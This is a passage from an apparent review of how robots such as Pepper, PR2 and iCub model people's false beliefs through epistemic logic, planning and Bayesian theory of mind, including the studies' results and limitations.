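| 10: A leaves | box 2 | box 2 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 4 |

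At the end, A and B both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, because each put it there. Neither saw the other do it, so each wrongly thinks the other still believes the cube is in box 1. An observer that tracked only first-order beliefs would miss both mistakes.

Ten doublings could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, but only four remain reachable:

| World | Cube | A's arrow | B's arrow | C's arrow |
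|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | box 2 | w₂ | w₃ | w₁ |
| w₂ | box 2 | w₂ | w₄ | w₂ |
| w₃ | box 2 | w₄ | w₃ | w₃ |
| w₄ | box 1 | w₄ | w₄ | w₄ |

To find where A thinks B believes the cube is, the robot starts at w₁, follows A's arrow to w₂ and then B's arrow to w₄, where the cube is in box 1. To find where B thinks A believes it is, the robot follows B's arrow from w₁ to w₃ and then A's arrow, which also leads to w₄. C saw every move, and C's arrow loops at w₁, so C knows about both mistakes.

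Pepper got this right when people acted out the story in front of it. Its designers had worked through the task on paper beforehand but added nothing to the program for it. The answers still follow a form of the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Extended to pairs of people, the rule is that A thinks B believes the cube is where it was when A last knew B to be watching. The logic makes it possible to apply this rule consistently to any number of people and any depth of nested beliefs.

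### When the robot speaks up

The diagram also lets the robot decide whether a person needs to hear something. Dissing and Bolander programmed two simple cases. In one, person i tells the robot that they have come to pick up object c. The robot then looks for a box x that satisfies

In(c, x) ∧ ¬Bel(i, In(c, x))

which means that c is in x and i does not believe that it is. If there is such a box, the robot names it. If there is none, it stays silent. The condition is slightly broader than a false belief, because someone with no idea where c is would satisfy it too.

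In the other case, the person says nothing but reaches towards box b. The robot takes this to mean that they want something they believe is inside, and looks for an object x that satisfies

¬In(x, b) ∧ Bel(i, In(x, b))

which means that i wrongly believes x to be in b. If the search finds an object, the robot tells the person where it is now. At the end of the Sally-Anne story, the two conditions give these results:

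| What happens | Result of the search | What Pepper does |
|---|---|---|
| Sally says she has come for the red cube | box 2 | tells her it is in box 2 |
| Anne says she has come for the red cube | nothing | stays silent |
| Sally reaches for box 1 | red cube | tells her that, if she wants the red cube, it is in box 2 |
| Sally reaches for box 2 | nothing | stays silent |

Leonardo would try to infer which object Sally wanted. Pepper doesn't need to, because it makes its announcement conditional, but it sometimes tells people about an object they don't want. Dissing and Bolander present both cases as illustrations and did not test whether people found the announcements useful. Other researchers have studied that question in joint tasks.

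### The trial with fifty people

The robot gets its input from two depth cameras on tripods beside it, one facing the table and the other facing the people behind the table. Neural networks detect body poses and recognise faces. The cubes and boxes carry printed square markers that a program can easily identify. Simple rules turn these detections into actions. If a hand enters a small sphere around a cube, the robot records that the person has picked it up. If the cube then disappears at the opening of a box, the robot records that the person has put it in. If the cameras lose track of a person, the robot concludes that the person has left the room.

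Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs, in different places and under different lighting. Pepper identified the false belief correctly every time. In most runs, however, it missed at least one action, and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat it. This usually happened because someone moved a cube so fast that its marker blurred in the image.

The score of 25 out of 25 is therefore good evidence that the reasoning works on a correct list of actions, but weak evidence of how often the robot would be right if nobody checked that list. A missed action can make the answer wrong, and the robot can't tell that it has missed one. If it overlooked Anne's move, it would report that Sally's belief about the cube's location was correct. Dissing and Bolander give no figure for the runs in which nobody had to repeat anything, and their trial covered only the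 first-order task.

### What "provably" covers

Dissing and Bolander write that the robot will "provably pass" any false-belief task of any order, as long as its perception is correct and the story contains only actions that the system supports, which are moving cubes into and out of boxes and moving people into and out of the room. Within these limits, the claim is much stronger than a test score because it covers stories that nobody has tried. It rests on the paper's definitions of the update and the belief operator, but the paper gives no formal theorem. In 2014, Bolander had left the proof for tasks of arbitrary order to future work.

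The guarantee concerns the beliefs people should have according to the update rule, which, like Leonardo's belief stores, makes no allowance for people who forget or overlook things. Pepper also supports few actions, and they cover only one of the altered Sally-Anne stories discussed earlier, the one in which Sally stays and watches. It has no action for a phone call or for looking into a transparent box. It also equates seeing with being in the room, so if Sally watched through a window, it would conclude that she saw nothing.

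The system also never represents anyone as ignorant. The logic allows for ignorance, but Pepper starts from a single world, and its update gives each person exactly one arrow from each world. If a boy walks in after Sally has put the cube in box 1, his arrow leads to the world from before she did so. Pepper would then report that he believes the cube is in no box, when he actually does not know where it is.

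### Secret watching

Pepper also treats every change in who sees whom as public. When a person enters or leaves, the robot updates everyone's beliefs about who is present, including the beliefs of people outside. In the three-person task, for example, the robot assumes B noticed that A came back, even though B had left.

This rules out stories in which someone watches in secret. In one such story from Bolander's paper, John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves, then secretly watches through the window as Mary moves the bar to a box. Since Mary doesn't know he watched, she should think John believes the chocolate is still in the drawer. Bolander's rule gives this result because it checks separately for each world whether John sees Mary. He sees her in the actual world but not in the world Mary considers possible, so in that world he misses the move.

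Dissing and Bolander simplified the rule for the robot so that it checks who is watching only in the actual world and applies the result to all the other possible worlds. With John at the window, the robot would wrongly conclude that Mary thinks he knows about the move. They point out that the assumption of public changes isn't strictly necessary, so this limit comes from the robot's program rather than the underlying logic.

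### Recovering from a false belief

A more serious gap appears when Sally finds out she was wrong. Suppose she comes back, opens box 1 and finds it empty. Pepper has no action for looking into a box, so its diagram wouldn't change and it would keep reporting that she believes the cube is there. Even if she took the cube out of box 2, the update as Dissing and Bolander write it would only delete "the cube is in box 2" from the world she considers possible. That world would still have the cube in box 1, so Pepper would attribute this belief to her even while she held the cube. Making the update delete more facts would fix this case, but not the one where she finds box 1 empty.

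The difficulty comes from the logic itself. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates it with Alice, who believes she locked her office door. Bob tells her the door was open, and she trusts him. The standard logic handles new information by removing the worlds that conflict with it. But Alice considers only closed-door worlds possible, so none are left. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible, and when there are no such worlds, every statement counts as true in all of them. So Alice believes every statement, including both that the door was open and that it was closed.

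Plausibility models are the usual solution. They keep all the worlds and rank them for each person, who believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. Alice starts by ranking the closed-door world above the open-door world. Bob's remark reverses the order without removing either world, so she now believes the door is open. Similarly, if Sally found box 1 empty, she could move the box 2 world to the top. Dissing and Bolander say plausibility models are the minimum needed for tasks in which people recover from false beliefs. Such models would also make it easier to drop another of their assumptions, that the robot always knows the truth. Their current system treats whatever the robot has recorded as the actual world, and the robot cannot represent that it might be wrong.

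Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility models, which rely on rankings, cannot represent one effect of a public remark. If Bob says only that the door might be open, Alice may stop believing that it was closed without coming to believe anything new about it. The paper's method adds worlds where the door is open to those that Alice considers possible, and keeps the worlds where it is closed. It also allows for people who are mistaken about their own beliefs, which plausibility models rule out. The work is theoretical, and the paper reports no test on a robot.

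### Planning with other people's knowledge

Pepper's two rules for speaking up are fixed reactions. In epistemic planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that will bring about a desired state of knowledge, such as a person knowing where her glasses are. In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) built such a planner and ran it on Pepper. In one test, the robot and a person were each looking for a particular cube in four closed boxes, two within reach of each. The planner treats looking and speaking as actions like any other. It had the robot look into its own boxes and announce the person's cube if it was there, but say nothing about the other cubes. The planner also checks each step from the point of view of whoever has to take it, so a plan cannot depend on a person doing something she would have no reason to do.

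The planner can represent ignorance. Before anyone looks into a box, both the robot and the person have arrows to several worlds they consider possible. When the robot looks, the person learns that the robot knows what is inside, but not what it is. The planner can't represent false beliefs, because it uses a logic of knowledge in which every world has an arrow to itself. The actual world is therefore always among those a person considers possible, so nobody can be certain of something untrue. Bolander and colleagues call this a significant limitation. The planner also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, and Pepper uses its lights to signal when the person can move.

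Planning takes far more computation than answering questions, because the program must work out the results of many possible sequences of actions. It can reduce this work by merging worlds in which exactly the same statements of the logic are true. Bolander and colleagues tried this on a game in which two agents take turns tossing a coin and only the one who tosses sees the result. Merging kept the number of worlds at two, when it would otherwise have doubled with each toss.

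Merging isn't enough in general. Bolander and Andersen showed in 2011 that unrestricted epistemic planning is undecidable, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Researchers therefore restrict the problem to make it decidable. Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) do this in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* by limiting how many levels deep agents reason about one another. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026) train a neural network to estimate how far a state is from the goal, which helps a planner search larger problems. Until recently such planners were hard to compare because many used their own language to describe problems. Burigana and Fabiano (2026) provide a common language in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, and they organised the first International Epistemic Planning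 Competition around it in Dublin in 2026.

Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, measured how much time a limit on depth saves. Their planner starts at the lowest depth that can express the goal and goes deeper only if it finds no plan. In one problem, an agent has to turn on several switches. A different supervisor watches each switch being turned on, while the other supervisors think nothing has happened. With eight switches, the planner took 16 seconds, and a version without the limit took 5 minutes. With nine, the planner took 3 minutes, and the version without the limit had found no plan after 30 minutes. In the published version, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) also report better performance than an established planner, EFP 2.0, on several standard problems.

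The switches suit this method especially well because the goal is only that they are all on, so the planner can ignore everyone's beliefs and shrink each state to a single world. A goal such as Sally knowing where the cube is requires a depth of at least one, and each extra level adds another exponential to the upper limit on the running time. At depth 0, that limit grows roughly as 2 to the power of the number of agents and facts, and at depth 1 as 2 to the power of that result. But if the depth, agents and facts are all fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem, which may be enough for a robot that deals with a few people and a few boxes.

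## Telling a partner what they missed: robots in joint tasks

Pepper tells anyone who reaches for the wrong box where the red cube is, whether or not they want the cube. A robot that shares a task with a person can better judge what to say, because it knows which steps remain and who has to do them. In joint tasks, researchers can also measure whether tracking a partner's beliefs improves the work and whether the partner notices.

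### Beliefs about a shared plan

Rachid Alami's group at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, has built several systems for this purpose. *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities* (Milliez, Warnier and colleagues, 2014) describes SPARK, a program that turns the geometry of a scene into facts, such as what is on the table and what each person can see or reach. SPARK keeps separate facts for each agent, much like Leonardo's belief stores, and it passed the Sally-Anne test.

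Those facts concern only the surroundings. Devin and Alami (2016), in *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, added what the person believes about the task itself. Devin (2017), in *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*, gives the full method. The robot's record for a person H has four parts:

MS(H) = ⟨g(H), gR(H), SP(H), WS(H)⟩

The first two are the goal H is pursuing and the goal H thinks the robot is pursuing. SP(H) is the shared plan as H understands it, with each step marked as done, under way, possible now or due later. WS(H) contains the facts H believes about the world.

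Some facts are observable, such as a book being on a shelf, and others are not, such as whether an opaque bottle is full. A person learns a non-observable fact only by doing the action that causes it, watching someone else do it, or hearing about it. The robot also assumes that people draw simple conclusions. If its human partner knew a step was due and can now see its effects, the robot marks the step as done in the partner's version of the plan.

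The robot compares H's version of the plan with its own whenever something changes, and applies these rules:

- If H has to act next but doesn't know that the step is possible, the robot tells H which earlier step is complete or which condition now holds.
- If H thinks a step is possible when it isn't, the robot corrects the belief behind the mistake.
- If the robot is about to do something H doesn't expect, it announces the action.
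- If H knows what to do but does nothing, the robot waits if H is busy or away. Otherwise it asks H to act, and if that fails it makes a new plan without the step.

It also reports when the goal has been reached or has become impossible. It leaves all other differences between the two versions alone.

### Clearing a table

In Devin's main example, a person and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, have to take three books off a table, sweep it and put the books back. Only the robot can reach the grey book, only the person can reach the blue one, and both can reach the white one. Only the robot can sweep. The first plan leaves the white book to the person.

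| Event | What has really happened | The person's beliefs, as the robot estimates them | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person moves the blue book and leaves | blue book moved, grey book under way | the same | finishes the grey book, then waits |
| The person stays away | blue and grey books moved | grey book still under way | makes a new plan, moves the white book and sweeps |
| The person returns and sees the shelves | all books moved, table swept | all books moved, table not yet swept | says that the table has been swept |
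| The person hears this | the same | the same as the robot's | puts books back together with the person |

The person missed the end of one action and all of two others, but the robot mentions only the sweeping. The person can see the books on the shelves. But Devin assumes that a swept table looks the same as an unswept one, and the person needs to know the table has been swept before they can put the blue book back.

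The rule would produce the same message whether the person was sure the robot hadn't swept or had no idea. Either way the person lacks a fact that the next step requires, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish a false belief from ignorance. A less realistic simplification is that the person and the robot always have the same plan and can disagree only about the status of its steps. In the example, the robot assumes the person knows the plan it made while they were out of the room.

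### How much the robot has to say

Devin first measured how much this reduces the robot's talking, using 100 simulated runs in which the person left and came back at random times. The robot gave an average of 0.94 pieces of information while clearing the table. A robot that reported every action the person had missed gave 2.14, and one that reported all its own actions gave 3.72. In a second task, which involved scanning coloured objects and storing them in boxes, the averages were 0.41, 2.61 and 10. These results show that the robot talked less, but not that it told people everything they needed to know. The method assumes that people notice and understand every action they are looking at.

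A later simulation compared four robots on a version of the scanning task. Two used an older system that decided in advance who would do each step. One of these said nothing unless the work got stuck, and the other announced everything. The two new robots tracked beliefs and left some decisions open, such as who would store a cube that both the robot and the person could reach. One asked the person, and the other watched and adapted. The table averages Devin's results over six kinds of simulated partner, with ten runs each.

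| Robot | Statements and questions per run | Conflicting decisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Silent unless stuck | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Announces everything | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Tracks beliefs and asks | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Tracks beliefs and adapts | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The "silent" robot spoke about as often as the two that tracked beliefs, because its partners didn't know it had scanned a cube and stood waiting until it asked them to continue. It was also generally the slowest. The conflicts measure belief tracking less directly, since many arose from the older system fixing in advance which scanning area the robot would use.

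Devin then had 21 people work with all four versions of the robot, in random order, on a real PR2. In early trials, some people had hurried back from the next room to avoid missing anything the robot did, so the experimenter called each participant away to build something from Lego. This made sure that everyone missed part of the work.

People gave the new robots higher overall ratings than the old ones (p = 0.001) and preferred them on five of the six parts of the questionnaire. The exception was speech (p = 0.31), the part that bears most directly on telling people what they missed. The new robots also divided the work more flexibly, so the study cannot show how much of the preference came from belief tracking. The speech comparison also averages the scores of the silent robot and the talkative one. Compared with each separately, the robot that asked questions scored higher on speech than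 the silent robot, but not significantly higher than the talkative one.

Some participants felt stressed and found the robot's constant talk comforting, because they didn't have to make decisions or interpret what it was doing. But they expected the talk to become "annoying" if they worked with the robot repeatedly. Devin suggests that the robot should ask questions when it meets someone new and adapt without asking once the person is used to it. She also warns that newcomers are happy just to play with a robot, so a single session is a poor test of what would irritate them in daily use.

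### Planning the message in advance

Devin's robot reacts to gaps in a person's knowledge after they arise. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, built a planner that predicts such gaps before the work starts. In one of their examples, a person leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta while the robot salts the water and turns on the stove. When the person returns, they will see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so the plan includes a message about the salt. In another example, someone has already moved the pasta to the kitchen without the person knowing. The planner predicts that the person will see it there, so it includes no message.

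Favier and colleagues call a difference in beliefs relevant if it changes which actions the person could take, or what one of those actions would do. When the planner finds a relevant difference, it searches for the shortest correction, trying single facts first, then pairs, and so on, until none of the person's remaining errors is relevant.

They tested the planner on the pasta task and on a task of filling and sending boxes, with 512 starting situations each. In 448 of each 512, the person and the robot began with different beliefs. An earlier planner, which assumed that everyone knows about every action, found a workable plan in 21.8% of all cases. It always succeeded when the beliefs matched at the start, but in only about one in ten of the other cases. The new planner solved all of them, and 61.9% of its plans included a message. In many of the others, the person would discover the truth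 by looking. No people took part, so "workable" means the plan succeeds if people form beliefs as the planner predicts.

The planner cannot represent a person seeing that something is absent, a limitation similar to Pepper's trouble with an empty box. If a person wrongly thinks the pasta is in the kitchen, the planner's model of them keeps that belief even when they are standing in the kitchen. The robot would then tell them something they could already see.

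### Hints in a brick game

An experiment with the humanoid robot iCub isolates the partner's point of view more cleanly. In *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2022) had 22 people build towers of up to five Lego bricks, and analysed data from the 20 who understood the instructions. Each colour had a point value, and no brick could be worth more than the one below it. Of the eight bricks on the table, two were hidden from the person and two from the robot. The robot could give hints only by looking at a brick.

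Everyone played with two programs that both always chose one of the most valuable bricks the robot could see. The programs differed when two bricks tied and one of them was hidden from the person. One program used what both players could see to choose the hint that would tell the person most about the hidden brick. The other used only the robot's view.

| Point in the game | Bricks that matter | Hint from common ground | Hint from the robot's view | Success with common ground | Success with the robot's view |
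|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | two red (10 points), one hidden from the person | hidden red | visible red | 95% | 48% |
| Middle | two green (8 points), one hidden from the person | hidden green | visible green | 100% | 62% |
| Late | two blue (4 points), one hidden from the person; two yellow (6 points), hidden from the robot | visible blue | hidden blue | 84% | 38% |

Success in the first two rows means taking the hidden brick within two moves, and in the last row it means taking a yellow brick. For the late hint, if the robot looks at the visible blue brick, the person can conclude that the hidden one is worth no more than blue, and so take a yellow one. If the robot looks at the hidden brick, that brick could still be green, and many people took it. Matarese and colleagues found significant differences between the programs at all three points (p = 0.02 for the late hint and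 p < 0.001 for the others).

The hints filled gaps in the person's knowledge but did not correct false beliefs. They worked only if the person also reasoned about the robot, assuming that it knew which bricks the person couldn't see. The experimenters had told the robot which bricks the person could see, so it did not infer this itself.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Matarese and colleagues acknowledge that at these points the second program did the opposite of the first. They therefore simulated a fairer comparison, in which the second program broke ties at random and simulated players behaved like the real participants. The advantage fell from 47 percentage points to 19 at the first move, and from 46 to 16 at the late one. In the middle of the game it rose slightly, from 38 points to 41. This rise is puzzling, because by their own numbers a robot that gave each hint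 half the time should have led to about 80% success, not the 59% they report.

People played better with the first program than with the second, but they did not find the robot more likeable or intelligent, or feel closer to it. The experimenters had even told them before each session that a new program was controlling the robot.

### Noticing a wrong answer

People notice when a robot misstates what someone believes. In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues showed 60 people an online video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, taking the Sally-Anne test with a ball, a cup and a bag. The robot followed a script in which it correctly said where the ball was and where it had been, then gave either a right or a wrong answer about where the absent woman would look for it.

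| Rating | Robot passed | Robot failed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (mean rank) | 37.2 | 24.6 | < 0.01 |
| Recognises what people think (mean rank) | 41.4 | 21.0 | < 0.001 |
| Predicts what people will think (standardised score) | 0.35 | −0.31 | 0.001 |
| Adapts to what people think (standardised score) | 0.25 | −0.21 | < 0.05 |
| Predicts what people will do (mean rank) | 35.6 | 26.1 | < 0.05 |

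The mean ranks come from ordering all 60 viewers from the lowest rating to the highest, so two groups with the same opinion would both average about 30. On the standardised scales, 0 is the average. The gap between the groups on predicting people's thoughts is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Ratings of how alive the robot seemed did not differ significantly.

Viewers also thought the robot that passed was better at telling individuals apart (p < 0.001), although nothing in the videos tested this. One wrong answer seems to have lowered their opinion of the robot's social abilities in general. Sturgeon and colleagues showed no video of the robot getting an ordinary question wrong, so viewers may have been reacting to a mistake of any kind. Of the 60 viewers, 45 expected the robot to answer correctly before they heard its answer.

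A video study like this can show what observers conclude from a robot's answer, but not whether they would work better with the robot. The brick game did measure how well people worked. Neither program made an obvious mistake in the game, since every hint pointed to a good brick, which may be why people's ratings did not change. If so, ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

### When to speak

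The choice between speaking and staying silent comes down to a comparison. It is worth telling a partner something if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the partner doesn't know it and won't find out in time, L is the loss that would result, and c is the cost of the interruption. The LAAS systems use a crude version of this. They treat p as 0 or 1, and they speak whenever the gap affects what the partner can do, without estimating how much harm it would cause. Favier and colleagues call their planner "myopic" for this reason.

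The harm depends on whether the partner waits or acts. In the tests, about 80% of the earlier planner's failures involved an action that could not work, and the other 20% ended with everyone waiting. Waiting is easier to repair, because someone who acts on a false belief may do damage before the robot can respond. If a person who should act does nothing, Devin's robot first assumes it has misjudged what they know and asks them to act.

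*MindHelper* (2026) sets a higher threshold for stepping in. Its robot stays silent about a false belief until the belief blocks the person's task. In one example, David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after he fails to find it. This avoids needless interruptions but lets the person waste time searching, which is reasonable for a misplaced apple but not for a hazard such as a hot stove. The system in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) uses a language model to select which moved household objects are relevant enough to mention.

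Recent experiments with people vary what help a machine offers without being asked. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares two robots that help people identify a suspect by answering yes-or-no questions. One only answers, and the other also offers guidance when the person seems to be struggling. Responding to signs of difficulty does not require a model of what the person believes.

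*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studies another option, speaking while admitting doubt. An AI system places puzzle pieces on a board that its human partner can't see, and the partner judges from its messages whether it chose the right piece. In one condition, the system adds a warning whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. In another, the experimenters add the same warning exactly when the system is wrong, to show how useful warnings could be if the system always detected its own mistakes. The experiment tests whether warnings help people spot errors. It doesn't test whether they help the pair finish the puzzle sooner, because participants judge recorded interactions that their answers can't change.

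## Inferring beliefs from actions with Bayesian models

A Bayesian model gives a probability to every combination of beliefs and desires the target might have, and revises these probabilities as the target acts. Leonardo and the LAAS robots do not estimate such probabilities. The model relies on a planner, a program that works out what an agent would do given what it believes and wants. The observer uses the planner in reverse, to infer from an action the beliefs and desires that would explain it. Researchers call this inverse planning, after *Action understanding as inverse planning* by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009).

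Early Bayesian models assumed that the target knew the whole state of the world, so they could infer its goals but not its false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They built their model, called Bayesian theory of mind, to explain how people infer each other's mental states. Roboticists and AI researchers later adopted it.

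### A planner run backwards

The model describes the target as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard way to describe an agent that must plan under partial observability. The target perceives whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and tends to choose the actions that it expects to satisfy its desires at the least cost. For a single action, the observer's inference is:

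Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action and S is the situation. P is what the target perceives, D is what it wants, and B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after perceiving P. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The observer starts with how likely each combination of belief, desire and situation was beforehand. It multiplies this by the chance that the target would perceive P in that situation, the chance that P would change its belief from B₀ to B₁, and the chance that a target with belief B₁ and desire D would do A. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

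The two middle factors are forward inference, the same steps that Leonardo carries out with its visual filter and belief code. Inverse inference enters through the factor that contains the action. To calculate it, the observer needs the planner, which gives each action an expected utility (its expected reward minus its cost). The model then assumes that

Pr(A | B₁, D) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of A)

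where β measures how reliably the target picks the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random. At β = 2.5, the value that best matched people's judgements in the first experiment below, an action worth one unit more than another is about 12 times as likely. The formula therefore allows for some mistakes in acting, so one odd step does not rule out a hypothesis.

### One reach, two explanations

Suppose someone has swapped the cookies in box A with the chips in box B. An observer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that another person missed the swap, and has no idea which snack that person wants. 95% of the time, people reach for the box they believe holds the snack they want. The person now reaches for box A.

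| What the person believes | What they want | Probability before | Chance of reaching for A | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cookies in A (missed the swap) | cookies | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.855 |
| cookies in A (missed the swap) | chips | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| chips in A (saw the swap) | cookies | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| chips in A (saw the swap) | chips | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |

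The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.5. The probability that the person wants cookies has risen from 0.5 to 0.86. The probability that they have a false belief is 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, the same as before.

Someone who missed the swap reaches for A to get cookies, and someone who saw it reaches for A to get chips. The two goals are equally likely, so the reach doesn't change the probability that the person saw the swap. The observer does learn how belief and desire go together. The probability is now 0.95 that the person is either mistaken and wants cookies, or correct and wants chips.

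Learning either the person's belief or their desire also tells the observer about the other. If the observer knows that the person wants cookies, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of a false belief rises to 0.4275 / 0.43 = 0.994. If the observer knows that the person wants chips, it falls to 0.32. Actions alone cannot separate belief from desire, so the observer needs other evidence about at least one of them. In this example, that evidence is the 0.9 probability of a false belief, which comes from forward inference. If it were 0.5 instead, the reach would leave both the belief and the desire at 0.5.

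A second action can help if the observer knows what the person saw in between. Suppose the person opens A, sees the chips and can work out that the cookies are in B. Whatever they believed before, they now have a true belief, so their next move mainly reveals what they want, and that in turn explains the first reach. With the same 95% rule, the numbers are:

| What the person does | Wants cookies | Had a false belief |
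|---|---|---|
| reaches for A | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| then closes A and goes to B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| or takes the chips from A | 0.24 | 0.49 |

### The food trucks

Baker and colleagues' main experiment uses a sequence of this kind. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, either of which can be empty, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one.

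People who watched this animation judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appeared on the screen, in the far spot. The model's inferences match theirs. The detour takes effort, so it makes sense only if he hoped for something better than Korean food. If he had wanted Lebanese food, he would have stayed when he found it.

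Sixteen people at MIT each watched a large set of such animations and rated the student's desires and initial belief. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings for 73 of the animations with those from the full model and three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic uses no mental states and derives its ratings from the direction the student moves. The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is from a second experiment.

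| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief cannot predict beliefs at all, and it also does worse on desires. A student who knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have no reason to go there and come straight back, so the model has to explain his walk through odd preferences or random errors. NoCost fails on beliefs because it assumes that walking takes no effort, so a trip round the building is no sign that he expected to find anything there.

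In the third column, a rule about movement predicted people's judgements of belief about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and that the rule needed ten fitted weights for this experiment and 48 new ones for the next. These are good reasons to prefer the full model overall, but the belief ratings from the first experiment are not enough on their own to show that it is better.

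In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online could not see the food carts. They knew that the student preferred cart A to B and B to C, that the north, west and east spots each held one cart, and that A and B might be closed. They had to work out which cart was where from his path alone. In one case he looked at the north spot, went to look at the west one, and returned to the north to eat. Most people concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. If he had seen A open in the north, he would have stayed, and if he had seen C there, he would have gone on to check the east after finding A closed. The model gave the same answer, using the same principles as before. A robot could likewise use a person's search as evidence about places the robot can't see.

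All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, which is what a psychological theory needs, but not accuracy, because the student was a moving triangle and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations because no rational agent would have behaved that way, although real people sometimes wander or change their minds. They drew the student's field of view on the screen, so participants didn't have to do level 1 perspective-taking.

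### Pepper and the stolen toy

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023) put the model into Pepper, the robot that Dissing and Bolander had programmed with logic. Their paper, *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, recreates a 2009 experiment by Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello with 18-month-old infants. A searcher puts a toy in one of two boxes. A tricker moves it to the other box while the searcher is either out of the room or watching. The searcher then tries to open the first box.

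When the searcher had not seen the toy being moved, the infants opened the box that now held it. When the searcher had seen the move, they helped open the empty box, apparently because they inferred that someone who knew where the toy was must want something else. The searcher acts the same way in both cases, so an observer can tell what the searcher wants only by considering what the searcher believes.

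Hellou and colleagues first ran 500 simulated sequences, in each of which the searcher visited the boxes eight times. A searcher who wanted the toy went to the box where they believed it was, and one who didn't went to the other box. The experimenters varied how often the searcher had a false belief, and how often they wanted the toy, from never to always in steps of 25%. The model's estimates followed the true rates. For example, when the searcher was mistaken half the time, the model attributed a false belief about half the time. But these overall rates don't show how often the model was right about individual visits, since errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

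The model estimated desire well only when the searcher was standing at a box. When Hellou and colleagues included every moment of the search, the model estimated that a searcher who wanted the toy half the time wanted it less than 40% of the time. Until someone approaches a box, their movements are consistent with both wanting the toy and not wanting it, but the model gave "not interested" a higher probability instead of treating the two as equally likely.

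The model's results also depended somewhat on numbers the designers had to choose. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Hellou and colleagues tried four sets of rewards for going to each box. Three gave similar results. With the fourth, which gave 50 points for the preferred box and 25 for the other, the model inferred that the searcher mostly wanted the toy, although the true figure was half.

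They then staged one interaction of each kind in front of the real robot. Pepper recognised the two people's faces, tracked a red ball that served as the toy, and identified the boxes by printed markers. Pepper pointed out the box with the ball when the searcher had missed the swap, and acknowledged that the searcher was not interested in the ball when they had watched the swap. Both responses fit what the infants did. However, the robot's estimate of the searcher's interest in the ball fell whenever they walked away from it. In Baker and colleagues' model, desires stay fixed throughout an episode, which prevents this drift.

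The demonstration shows that the model can run on a robot and lead it to a sensible choice, but it provides little evidence about how much inverse inference helps detect false beliefs. Pepper could see the ball move and whether the searcher was present, so forward inference was enough to identify the mistake. Like Leonardo, Pepper needed the person's action only to infer what they wanted.

### When the person directs the robot

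In the next version, the person tells the robot what to do instead of opening boxes. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) present this model, called Hierarchical Bayesian Theory of Mind, in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* A person and a simulated robot tidy a room that contains a ball and a teddy bear. The person sees where the toys are, then fog covers the room and the toys change places. The person tells the robot which side to start on, and the robot finds the wrong toy there.

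"Hierarchical" refers to the planner, which splits the job into collecting and delivering each of the two toys and learns each part by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Training lasted 10,000 rounds, and the toys were swapped in half of them. To estimate what the person believes and wants at each step, the model combines what happened before and after that step.

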